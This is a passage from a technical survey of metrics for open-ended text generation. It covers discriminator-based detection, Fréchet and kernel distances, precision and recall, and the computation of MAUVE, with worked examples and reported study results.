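Holtzman and colleagues worked around this by mixing the truncated distribution with the model's original one, giving the original a weight of 0.1. In the ship example, this raises the probability of "fog" under nucleus sampling from 0 to 0.8 percent. They collected 4,000 ratings for each decoding method, on GPT-2 Large texts of up to 200 tokens. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 scored 0.97 and top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for ancestral sampling and 0.19 for top-k with k = 40. Because of the mixing, the nucleus and top-k scores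 describe smoothed versions of these methods, which can still occasionally produce an unsuitable token.

HUSE also requires the exact probability of each text. This rules out most diffusion language models, for which researchers generally can't compute it.

### Training a discriminator

A discriminator requires only texts, without ratings or probabilities. Researchers collect equal numbers of human and generated texts, set some of each aside, and train a classifier on the rest. They usually fine-tune an existing language model to output a label instead of the next token. The score is the classifier's accuracy on the texts they set aside, because a large classifier can memorise the texts it was trained on.

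The best possible accuracy is 1 − e, which equals (1 + TV)/2. A trained discriminator with an accuracy of a on new texts therefore shows that

TV ≥ 2a − 1

An accuracy of 81 percent, for example, means that the total variation distance is at least 0.62. The distance could be much larger, because a better discriminator might find differences that this one missed. An accuracy of 50 percent may mean that the generated text is just like human text or that the discriminator is weak. In 2019, Hashimoto and colleagues considered trained discriminators too unreliable for rigorous evaluation.

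### Top-k text: hard for people, easy for a classifier

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, compared how well people and discriminators detect the same kinds of generated text. They generated text with GPT-2 Large using ancestral sampling, top-k sampling (k = 40) and nucleus sampling (p = 0.96). For each method, they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on up to 250,000 generated texts and as many excerpts from web pages. They used web pages from the same distribution as GPT-2's training data so that the classifier couldn't rely on a difference in genre.

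The human judges read an excerpt in stages, first 16 tokens, then 32 and so on up to 192, and guessed the source at each stage. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, performed at about chance level. Ippolito and colleagues then recruited university students and took them through ten examples first. These are the results for the full excerpts, with the students as the human judges:

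| Decoding method | Students' accuracy | BERT's accuracy | BERT's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 88% | 0.99 |
| Ancestral sampling | 71% | 79% | 0.92 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 81% | 0.89 |

AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen generated text a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on the score threshold used to separate the two labels.

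Top-k text was the hardest for the students to identify and the easiest for BERT. Ranked from most to least human-like, the order is top-k, ancestral, nucleus by the students' accuracy and ancestral, nucleus, top-k by BERT's. The Spearman correlation between these rankings is −0.5, which means little by itself with only three methods. The order of ancestral and nucleus sampling is also uncertain, because Ippolito and colleagues treat them as equally hard for people, and BERT's AUC reverses the order that its accuracy gives. The disagreement over top-k sampling is much clearer, and it means that no metric can agree fully with both the students' ranking and BERT's.

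This is probably because people and classifiers rely on different clues. The 500 most common tokens make up as much as 80 percent of top-k text, while in human text and text from the other two methods it takes at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share. Readers don't notice this skew, but even a simple classifier that only counted words identified top-k text with 79 percent accuracy, compared with about 60 percent for the other methods. People instead notice errors of meaning, such as a generated text that described Atlanta as the information hub of the nation's capital. Top-k sampling prevents many such errors by excluding unlikely words, but this also distorts the word counts.

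These results also show how far HUSE can exceed 2e. BERT's accuracy of 81 percent on nucleus text limits 2e to 0.38, while Holtzman and colleagues reported a HUSE score of 0.97 for nearly the same setting. However, they smoothed the distribution and gave the model up to 40 tokens of context, whereas the texts BERT classified were generated from a single token. Smoothing probably explains little of the gap, because BERT was almost as accurate on untruncated text. HUSE's two coordinates per text apparently leave out much of what a classifier can learn from the words.

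### A discriminator's accuracy depends on its training data

Ippolito and colleagues also tested each discriminator on text from the other decoding methods. This table shows its accuracy in percent:

| Training texts | Tested on top-k | Tested on nucleus | Tested on ancestral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1 | 57.1 | 43.8 |
| Nucleus | 79.1 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Ancestral | 47.8 | 63.7 | 81.7 |
| Equal mixture | 88.7 | 74.2 | 72.2 |

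The choice of training texts can reverse the ranking. Ancestral sampling appears to be the most human-like method when the discriminator is trained on top-k text, and top-k does when it is trained on ancestral samples. A fair comparison requires training a new discriminator for every setting. Pillutla and colleagues did this when they compared MAUVE's rankings with discriminator accuracy and found a strong correlation, but they note that it takes a lot of computation for large models.

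Discriminator accuracy also depends on length and context. For nucleus and ancestral sampling without context, accuracy rose from about 55 percent on the shortest excerpts to 81 percent on the longest. For top-k text without context, a discriminator was right about 90 percent of the time after only two tokens, because the first token always came from the same 40 candidates. Starting each text with one human-written token reduced this to about 65 percent.

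The human sample can distort the score too. Dubois and colleagues trained discriminators based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on text from Llama-3.2-3B. With training data from all their decoding settings, accuracy was at least 95 percent for every setting. When they replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source, average accuracy fell to 72 percent. They conclude that the discriminator had mostly overfitted to its human training texts. Even without this problem, accuracies between 95 and 100 percent leave little room to rank settings.

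### Detectability against perceived quality

Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested how excluding tokens that humans use relates to detection and to quality. They generated 1.86 million texts with six open models and 59 decoding settings, and compared them with 5,261 human texts. Their classifiers used only two features of each text: its average log-probability per token under a separate language model, and a measure of how few of its two-, three- and four-token phrases repeat. The classifiers' AUC averaged about 0.97 across models, settings and kinds of text.

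The ranking of decoding methods differed from BERT's. Beam search was the easiest to detect, with an average AUC of 0.997, and top-k was the hardest, at 0.948, followed by nucleus sampling at 0.956. This doesn't directly contradict Ippolito and colleagues' result, because the averages cover many values of k and p, including very restrictive ones. The software's defaults may also have added truncation beyond the nominal amount. Still, discriminators with different features and training data can disagree with each other as well as with people.

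When trained only on GPT-2 XL text, these random forest classifiers performed almost as well on five newer models as classifiers trained on each model's own text, with an average AUC of 0.949 compared with 0.950. Both kinds of classifier were trained on text from many decoding settings, unlike Ippolito and colleagues' discriminators, each of which was trained on only one setting and mostly failed on the others.

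To test whether Type II errors make text easier to detect, Garcés Arias and colleagues ranked six more settings by the share of human-used tokens each one excludes. For Qwen2-7B, this ranking exactly matched the ranking by AUC. For GPT-2 XL, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.83 depending on the classifier, so the evidence for a general link is mixed.

The quality scores came from existing human ratings of 300 texts, which Garcés Arias (2026) describes in more detail in *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation*. Each of 50 prompts from news and encyclopedia articles had one human continuation and five by Qwen2.5-7B, each produced with a different decoding method. Two people rated every text for overall quality from 1 to 5. The correlation between these ratings and the estimated probability of machine authorship was 0.097, which is not statistically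 distinguishable from zero. It would be near −1 if detectability were simply the reverse of quality.

Beam search texts were the easiest to detect and also received the lowest average rating of any method, 2.00, compared with 3.26 for human texts. Contrastive search, which chooses among the model's top candidates while penalising repetition, averaged 2.30. People rated only one configuration of it, which had an average AUC of 0.934 in the larger experiment. Some of the configurations they did not rate were close to undetectable, with an AUC as low as 0.53.

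The two raters often disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.529 between them. This disagreement would weaken a real correlation, but a standard correction for it raises the 0.097 only to about 0.12. The ratings also contain a clear signal, since they correlated at 0.536 with a measure from Garcés Arias's separate analysis of the 250 machine texts. That measure was how closely the build-up of repeated phrases over a text followed the pattern in human texts.

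## Fréchet distance, kernel distance, and precision and recall

Fréchet distance, kernel distance, and precision and recall apply fixed formulas to two sets of embeddings, one from human texts and one from generated texts. They therefore avoid the training that a discriminator needs on examples of every setting it judges.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but suppose an encoder places every text on a line, with politics on the left and sport on the right. Four human texts lie at −7, −6, 6 and 7, and four generated texts lie at −9, −2, 2 and 9. The generated texts miss both topics, because two fall between them and two lie beyond them.

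### Fréchet distance

Fréchet distance treats each cloud as a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. A Gaussian is fully described by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The squared distance is

d² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + Tr(Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P Σ_Q)^(1/2))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In one dimension, with σ for the standard deviation, this reduces to

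d² = (μ_P − μ_Q)² + (σ_P − σ_Q)²

If human texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and generated texts have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the result is (4 − 0)² + (3 − 1)² = 16 + 4 = 20. The first term measures how far the average generated text is from the average human text. The second grows when the generated texts are more or less varied than the human texts.

The metric comes from image generation, where it is called Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) after Inception, the image classifier that supplies the embeddings. According to *M3-Score* (2026), it is still the most often reported metric in medical image synthesis. *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none* (2018) applied it to text by replacing the image classifier with InferSent, an encoder that represents a sentence as 4,096 numbers.

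Two months later, Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly tested what the distance detects in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018). When they removed whole topics from a collection of sentences, the distance rose sharply, but BLEU and Self-BLEU did not detect the loss. Deleting words also raised the distance. Swapping words within sentences affected the distance less than it affected BLEU, and they attribute this to an encoder that is not very sensitive to word position.

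Semeniuta and colleagues then compared an ordinary language model with eight generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to produce text that a discriminator can't tell from human text. People rated how grammatical and understandable the sentences were. The Spearman correlation between the nine models' distances and their average ratings is 0.80, but it falls to 0.61 without two GANs that produced near-gibberish. The language model had the smallest distance, although people rated one GAN slightly higher.

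Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, computed the Fréchet distance with the BERT and RoBERTa encoders and called the metric Fréchet BERT distance. They embedded each reply together with the message it answered, so that an irrelevant reply would change the embedding. On six collections of rated dialogues, the metric's Spearman correlation with human ratings of the systems ranged from 0.80 to 1.00 with RoBERTa and from 0.40 to 1.00 with BERT. The correlation for BLEU ranged from 0.14 to 0.80.

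These correlations are based on few systems. One collection with a perfect correlation contained four, and a random ordering of four systems would match the human ranking one time in 24. In the one collection with separate ratings for different qualities, the RoBERTa version correlated at 0.98 with relevance but only 0.43 with grammar.

### What the Gaussian assumption hides

In the example with politics and sport, both collections have a mean of 0 and a variance of 42.5, so their Fréchet distance is 0, even though the human texts cover two separate topics and the generated texts belong to neither. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) demonstrates the same failure with a mixture of four Gaussians. As the four move apart while the overall mean and covariance stay fixed, the mixture looks less like the single Gaussian it is compared with, but the distance remains 0.

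Xiang and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa worked better than BERT because its embeddings are closer to Gaussian. They ran a statistical test of normality on each dimension, where a score of 1 indicates a Gaussian. RoBERTa averaged between 0.68 and 0.73 on the six collections, and BERT between 0.57 and 0.67. This evidence is weak because the scores varied far more between dimensions than between the two encoders, and because dimensions that look Gaussian individually may not be jointly Gaussian.

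Text length can also distort the distance. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) found it sensitive to sentence length and compared only models whose sentence lengths matched the human data's. In Pillutla and colleagues' 2021 tests, the distance even improved as the generated texts got longer.

### Why small samples inflate Fréchet distance

Two samples from the same distribution never have the same mean. If each contains N texts, the expected squared gap between their means is 2/N times the total variance over all dimensions. A standard BERT embedding has 768 dimensions. If each has variance 1, the expected squared gap is about 10 for samples of 150 texts and 0.3 for samples of 5,000, even though the true distance is 0. Errors in the estimated covariance matrices increase the measured distance further. Xiang and colleagues had at most 150 dialogues per collection, too few to estimate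 a covariance matrix of that size well.

The effect persists in much larger samples. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports a distance of 11.65 between 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images of faces, and 8.31 with 10,000 of each. In *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues compared two sets of real photographs from the same source. With 10,000 images, the estimate was still about 8.1 and falling.

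Fréchet distance can rank models wrongly even when every model is scored on the same number of samples, because its bias depends on the model. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias is roughly K/N, where N is the number of samples and K depends on the generator. Suppose model A has a true distance of 10 and a K of 20,000, while model B has a true distance of 9 and a K of 40,000. With 10,000 samples, A scores 12 and B scores 13, so A ranks higher even though B is better. With 50,000 samples, A scores 10.4 and B scores 9.8, which is the correct order. Chong and Forsyth observed such a reversal between two image generators that differed only in their training runs.

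Their remedy is to compute the distance at several sample sizes, plot it against 1/N, and extend the fitted line to 1/N = 0. When one sample is twice the size of the other, this means doubling the larger sample's score and subtracting the smaller sample's score. Model A scores 12 with 10,000 samples and 11 with 20,000, which gives 2 × 11 − 12 = 10, its true distance. The same calculation gives a distance of about 5 for the face images, less than half the first estimate.

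### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares pairs of texts without fitting a curve. It uses a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two embeddings are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. (Despite the name, it doesn't assume that the embeddings follow a Gaussian.) The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls. If two distributions are identical, a human text and a generated text are on average as similar as two human texts or two generated texts. The squared MMD measures the departure from this:

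MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here E is an average, x and x′ are independent draws from the human distribution, and y and y′ are independent draws from the model distribution. With the Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two embedding distributions are identical.

Suppose the human distribution consists of just the four human positions on the line, each equally likely, and the generated distribution consists of the generated positions in the same way. With σ = 3, the average similarity is 0.487 between two human texts, 0.318 between two generated texts and 0.263 between a human and a generated text. MMD² is therefore about 0.28, whereas the Fréchet distance is zero.

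In practice, researchers estimate the three averages from the available pairs of samples. Pairing a text with itself always gives a similarity of 1, which biases the estimate upwards. Leaving these pairs out gives an unbiased estimate, though it can fall slightly below zero when the distributions are close. Bińkowski and colleagues used this version, with a polynomial kernel, on their two sets of photographs. With 2,000 images, their estimate was close to zero, while the Fréchet distance was still far from zero.

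The result depends on the bandwidth σ. If σ is tiny, every two different texts count as completely dissimilar, and a near miss scores as badly as nonsense. If σ is very large, all texts look alike. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between human texts. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also follows this rule for its metric, CHORD. In the example on the line, the median is 12.5, and using it as σ lowers MMD² from 0.28 to 0.0004. The rule does badly here because the median is the gap between politics and sport, which is far wider than the spread within either topic. With many dimensions, distances between texts usually vary less in relative terms, so the median is a more sensible choice.

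Energy distance needs no bandwidth, because it uses the distances between embeddings directly:

D = E‖x − y‖ − ½ E‖x − x′‖ − ½ E‖y − y′‖

For the texts on the line, the energy distance is 7.75 − 3.375 − 3.625 = 0.75. Energy distance is a special case of squared MMD in which the kernel is built from distances.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that the choice of encoder mattered more than the choice among these distances, although MMD needed fewer texts than Fréchet distance.

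### Precision and recall

Fréchet distance and MMD each combine Type I and Type II errors in one number. Precision and recall separate them. If Supp(P) is the set of texts that people could write and Supp(Q) is the set that the model could generate, then

precision = Q(Supp(P)), recall = P(Supp(Q))

Precision is the share of the model's output that people could have written, so it falls with Type I errors. Recall is the share of human writing that the model could have generated, so it falls with Type II errors. For the ship example, the values are:

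| Decoding method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Greedy | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Each truncation method loses a different amount of recall, so recall can rank them, which KL divergence could not do because it was infinite. But temperature 0.5 scores almost perfectly, even though it produces "harbour" 73 percent of the time and people write it 40 percent of the time. This happens because precision and recall depend only on whether a text is possible, not on how often it occurs.

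Nobody knows either set for real texts, so *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) estimates both from nearest neighbours. The method draws a sphere around each human embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest human neighbour. Together, the spheres form the human region, and precision is the share of generated embeddings inside it. Recall is the share of human embeddings inside the region built the same way from the generated embeddings.

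On the line, with k = 1, every human text has its nearest neighbour at distance 1, so the human region runs from −8 to −5 and from 5 to 8. No generated text lies in it, so precision is 0. The generated texts are further apart, with nearest neighbours at distances of 4 or 7, so their spheres are larger and together cover everything from −16 to 16, including every human text. Recall is therefore 1, although the model has produced no texts about politics or sport.

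### What one number hides

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of an image generator trained on photographs of faces. Two had almost the same Fréchet distance but clearly different precision. One of these produced good images with limited variety, and the other produced great variety, but nearly all its images were broken.

In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) ran a similar check with news articles. Their human collection contained articles about world affairs and sport. One stand-in for a model produced only world affairs articles, so it lacked variety. Another added business and technology, so half of its output was off topic. MAUVE gave both nearly the same score, but precision and recall distinguished the two faults.

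A single score can also lead developers to make the wrong trade-off. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that Fréchet distance can get worse while individual images get better, particularly when the reference images are widely dispersed. With separate scores for quality and variety, developers can see the trade-off, but they still have to decide how much variety to give up for quality.

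### Outliers and the number of neighbours

A single unusual text can change the result. Suppose the human sample on the line also contains a text at 40. Its nearest neighbour is at 7, so its sphere has a radius of 33 and covers everything from 7 to 73. The generated text at 9 now counts as human-like, and so would a nonsensical text at 60.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, measured this with generated images. Adding the most unusual tenth or so of the images to the sample raised recall by more than 11 percent on one dataset and 15 percent on another, although these images were more distorted than the rest. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case, a generated sample that consists only of the two training examples furthest from each other. Its precision is perfect, and with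 k = 1 its two huge spheres cover practically everything, so its recall is perfect too. This trick fails if the sample contains thousands of copies of the two examples, because every copy has neighbours at distance zero and the spheres shrink to points.

The choice of k matters just as much. On the line, raising k from 1 to 2 makes every human sphere reach the other topic, and precision jumps from 0 to 1. In larger samples the change is more gradual, but precision and recall both approach 1 as k grows. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3 with 50,000 images, and Le Bronnec and colleagues used k = 4 with 4,000 texts. Scores from studies with different choices aren't comparable.

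Even a perfect model doesn't reach 1 on precision and recall. When Naeem and colleagues drew both samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67. In another test, they started with ten equally common clusters and gradually shifted the generated sample towards one of them. Recall hardly changed until that cluster made up 90 percent of the sample.

They proposed two replacements. Density is the average number of human spheres that a generated point falls into, divided by k. An isolated outlier adds only one sphere to the count, while a densely populated region adds many. Coverage is the share of human spheres that contain at least one generated point. Scattered generated points can't inflate it, because it also uses human spheres. In the example on the line, coverage is 0, whereas recall was 1.

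For a perfect model, density averages 1 and expected coverage depends on k. A human sphere contains no generated point only if the k points nearest its centre are all human, which has a probability of about 1/2^k when the two samples are equally large. Expected coverage is therefore about 97 percent when k = 5. In the test with ten clusters, coverage fell steadily as the sample became more concentrated.

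### Instruction tuning: higher precision, lower recall

Le Bronnec and colleagues used precision and recall to study the effects of turning a pre-trained language model into a chat model. Developers do this through instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of requests and good answers, and they often then train it on human preferences. The study tested Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Mistral 7B, each in a pre-trained and a chat version. It also included Vicuna, an instruction-tuned model based on Llama-2, and two pre-trained Pythia models. The embeddings came from GPT-2 Large.

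In the first task, each model continued web articles from their first ten words. The chat versions had higher precision and lower recall than their pre-trained counterparts, meaning that more of their output resembled human web text but their output covered less of the variety in that text. MAUVE scores did not clearly differ between the two groups. Larger models had higher recall.

Comparisons between versions of one model are more reliable than comparisons between model families. Llama-2 and Mistral ran at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, while Pythia ran at 1, and temperature alone changes how varied the text is. The prompts also differed, since the chat models received an explicit request to continue the text.

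The second task was to write Wikipedia-style biographies. The human collection came from articles that Wikipedia's editors had marked as especially good, and the prompts contained varying numbers of example biographies. More examples raised precision for both kinds of model. They also raised the chat models' recall considerably, though it stayed below that of the pre-trained models. A chat model can therefore recover some of the lost variety when its prompt contains more examples.

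Le Bronnec and colleagues had no collection of human creative writing, so they compared the chat models with each other on 50 creative writing prompts. Measured against Llama-2 70B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. Nearly everything Mistral wrote fell within the larger model's range, but it didn't cover that whole range. These figures don't measure how close either model is to human writing.

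The effect depends somewhat on the encoder. When Le Bronnec and colleagues rescored the biographies with five other encoders, the correlations with the original scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.99 for precision and from 0.67 to 0.99 for recall. Drawing a different sample of human texts changed precision by about 0.024 on average, roughly five times as much as drawing new generated texts, so all models need to be compared with the same human texts.

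The models all date from 2023, so these results don't establish how much variety later chat models lose. Le Bronnec and colleagues also had GPT-3.5, rather than people, rate the biographies. They found that precision correlated with its quality ratings and recall with its diversity ratings. They tested the link between precision and quality only on pre-trained models, because GPT-3.5, itself a chat model, rated all the chat models highly.

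## How MAUVE is computed

Unlike precision and recall, MAUVE accounts for how often texts occur, not only which texts are possible. It sorts human and generated texts into the same clusters, calculates what share of each collection falls in each cluster, and summarizes the differences as a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the shares are identical. The method builds on research into image generators.

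### Precision–recall curves for images

Suppose texts fall into three clusters. Human texts are distributed over them as P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and generated texts as Q = (0.7, 0.3, 0). The model never produces texts from the third cluster and produces too many from the first. The surplus in the first cluster could count as a loss of precision, because the model produces these texts more often than people do, or as a loss of recall, because they replace other texts.

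Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, allow for both readings by drawing a curve. They split P and Q into a component that both share and a remainder that belongs to only one of them. The weight of the shared component in Q is the precision, and its weight in P is the recall. Different choices of the shared component give different pairs, and the best pairs come from varying a number t above 0:

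precision(t) = Σ min(t · P(x), Q(x))

recall(t) = Σ min(P(x), Q(x)/t)

For the three clusters, this gives:

| t | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The highest precision on the curve is 1 and the highest recall is 0.8, the same values the simpler definitions give. At t = 1, precision and recall both equal the overlap between the distributions, which is 1 minus the total variation distance. For temperature 0.5 in the ship example, the overlap is 0.667, so the curve reveals an error that does not show up in the two separate numbers.

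*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (2019) shows that the points on the curve are weighted sums of the two error rates of an ideal classifier. If the classifier attributes a text to the model whenever Q(x) > t · P(x), precision(t) is the share of generated texts it misclassifies plus t times the share of human texts it misclassifies.

To apply the method to images, Sajjadi and colleagues embedded real and generated images with the Inception classifier, grouped them together into 20 clusters, and compared the two cluster histograms. Because the clustering depends on a random start, they repeated it several times and averaged the curves. In one test, the real collection contained five classes of image. They compared it with a collection containing only four of these classes and another containing all five plus a sixth. The two had similar Fréchet distances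 from the real collection, but their curves differed clearly, with lower recall for the first and lower precision for the second.

### Divergence frontiers

Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019) placed this curve in a larger family in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*. They compared P and Q with a third distribution, R, using Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order. KL divergence is the Rényi divergence of order 1. Higher orders penalise a distribution more heavily for placing probability where the other has little.

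Their framework has two versions. The exclusive version measures the divergences of R from P and from Q, which are small only if R is concentrated where both P and Q have high probability. The inclusive version measures the divergences of P and of Q from R, which are small only if R covers everything that P or Q produces.

Earlier metrics are limiting cases. As the order falls to 0, only which texts are possible matters, as in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' precision and recall. As the order rises to infinity, the exclusive version gives Sajjadi and colleagues' curve. Djolonga and colleagues proved this for distributions over a finite number of items, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) extended the proof to general distributions.

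MAUVE uses the inclusive version with KL divergence. An R that is close to P may be far from Q, and the best compromises are mixtures of the two:

R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

Pillutla and colleagues give a short proof. For any R,

λ KL(P‖R) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖R) = λ KL(P‖R_λ) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖R_λ) + KL(R_λ‖R)

The last term is never negative, so no R can be closer than R_λ to both P and Q. As λ runs from 0 to 1, the point (KL(P‖R_λ), KL(Q‖R_λ)) traces a curve called the divergence frontier.

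Mixing solves the problem of infinite divergences. R_λ gives every text at least λ times its probability under P, so the ratio P(x)/R_λ(x) can't exceed 1/λ, and KL(P‖R_λ) is at most log(1/λ). Likewise, KL(Q‖R_λ) is at most log(1/(1 − λ)). Both are finite for any λ strictly between 0 and 1, even if the model can't produce some human texts.

The two ordinary KL divergences lie at the ends of the frontier. As λ approaches 1, R_λ approaches P, so KL(Q‖R_λ) approaches KL(Q‖P), the measure of Type I error. As λ approaches 0, KL(P‖R_λ) approaches KL(P‖Q), the measure of Type II error, which may be infinite. At λ = 1/2, the average of KL(P‖R_λ) and KL(Q‖R_λ) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric and never exceeds log 2 (about 0.693 with natural logarithms).

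### The curve and the area under it

Because the frontier can run off to infinity, MAUVE converts each divergence d into exp(−c · d), which is 1 when d is 0 and approaches 0 as d grows. The scaling constant c is 5 by default. Each λ then gives a point inside a square with sides of length 1:

(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R_λ)))

The score is the area under the curve through these points, after adding the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the three clusters, with natural logarithms:

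| λ | R_λ | KL(P‖R_λ) | KL(Q‖R_λ) | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | (0.70, 0.30, 0) | infinite | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0.25 | (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) | 0.146 | 0.052 | (0.772, 0.482) |
| 0.5 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.047 | 0.108 | (0.583, 0.789) |
| 0.75 | (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) | 0.010 | 0.169 | (0.430, 0.952) |
| Approaching 1 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0 | 0.236 | (0.308, 1) |

At λ = 0.5, for example, KL(P‖R) is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.047. The second cluster adds nothing because its share is the same in P, Q and R. KL(Q‖R) is 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.108, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two, 0.078.

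The curve starts at the top left corner of the square, runs level to (0.308, 1), and then bends down through the three middle points to the bottom right corner. Joining the points with straight lines gives these areas:

| Horizontal range | Width | Average height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.308 | 0.308 | 1.000 | 0.308 |
| 0.308 to 0.430 | 0.122 | 0.976 | 0.119 |
| 0.430 to 0.583 | 0.153 | 0.870 | 0.133 |
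| 0.583 to 0.772 | 0.189 | 0.635 | 0.120 |
| 0.772 to 1 | 0.228 | 0.241 | 0.055 |

The total is 0.735. With more values of λ, the area converges to 0.741, which is the MAUVE score.

If the model were perfect, every point would lie at (1, 1) and the area would be 1. If the two histograms had no cluster in common, the area would be 1/252 (about 0.004), the lowest possible score when c is 5. Franca and Tong's Periodic-400 and Top-64 IID generators got this score.

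Swapping P and Q mirrors the curve and leaves the area unchanged. A model that omits a fifth of human writing therefore gets the same score as one that adds an equivalent amount of text that people never write, if the two cases are otherwise mirror images, though their curves have different shapes. In the example, the curve meets the top edge of the square well to the right of the top-left corner, because KL(Q‖P) is finite, but touches the right edge only at the bottom, because KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

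The score depends heavily on the constant c. With c = 1, the same three clusters score 0.981 instead of 0.741. The ranking of two models is certain to be the same for every c only if one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, though Pillutla and colleagues state that c doesn't affect how models rank. If the curves cross, the ranking can change, because it follows Jensen–Shannon divergence when c is very large and the area under the original frontier when c is very small.

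### From texts to cluster histograms

In their main experiments, Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 human and 5,000 generated texts for each setting. On web text, they gave the generating model the first 35 tokens of a human article and compared its continuation with the human one, up to a total of 1,024 tokens. They used GPT-2 Large to turn each text into an embedding.

The embeddings have about a thousand dimensions, many of which carry little information. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and the software keeps enough of them to preserve 90 percent of the variance, according to MAUVE's function documentation, *Detailed API*.

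The next step is to cluster the human and generated texts together using k-means, so that each cluster covers the same region for both. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns every text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The software runs this from five random starts, with up to 500 rounds each. Pillutla and colleagues used k = 500.

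Counting the texts in each cluster gives the two histograms. The software then computes the curve on a grid of 25 steps and adds up the area under it, as in the example. The clustering must be redone for each new setting, because the texts from that setting help to form the clusters.

Some clusters contain texts from only one collection. For GPT-2 XL, about 2 percent of the entries in the two histograms were zero with nucleus sampling and 29 percent with greedy decoding. A zero may mean that the model can't produce such texts, or only that the sample contained none.

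The 2021 version of MAUVE used the raw counts. The 2023 version adds half a text to every cluster on both sides before computing the shares, a method called Krichevsky–Trofimov smoothing. For a cluster with m of a collection's n texts, the share becomes

(m + ½) / (n + k/2)

If the example used only ten human texts and ten model texts, the cluster counts would be 5, 3 and 2 for the human texts and 7, 3 and 0 for the model texts. Smoothing would raise the model's share of the third cluster from 0 to 0.5/11.5, or 4.3 percent, and lower the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.078 to 0.038. With 5,000 texts of each kind, smoothing would raise that share to only 0.01 percent. Smoothing did not change the ranking of the GPT-2 settings that Pillutla and colleagues tested.

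### Two other ways to summarise the frontier

The frontier integral needs neither the exponential nor the constant c. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, introduced it as a summary of the whole frontier. For each λ, it takes the weighted average of the two divergences, then averages over all λ and doubles the result:

FI = 2 ∫₀¹ [λ KL(P‖R_λ) + (1 − λ) KL(Q‖R_λ)] dλ

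The weights keep it finite. As λ approaches 0, KL(P‖R_λ) may grow without limit, but its weight shrinks faster than the divergence grows. The integral also has an exact solution. If p and q are a cluster's shares in the two histograms, the cluster contributes

(p + q)/2 − [pq / (p − q)] · ln(p/q)

A cluster contributes 0 if its shares in the two histograms are equal, and half its share in one histogram if it is missing from the other. In the example, the first cluster contributes 0.011, the second 0 and the third 0.1, for a total of 0.111. The frontier integral ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so lower is better.

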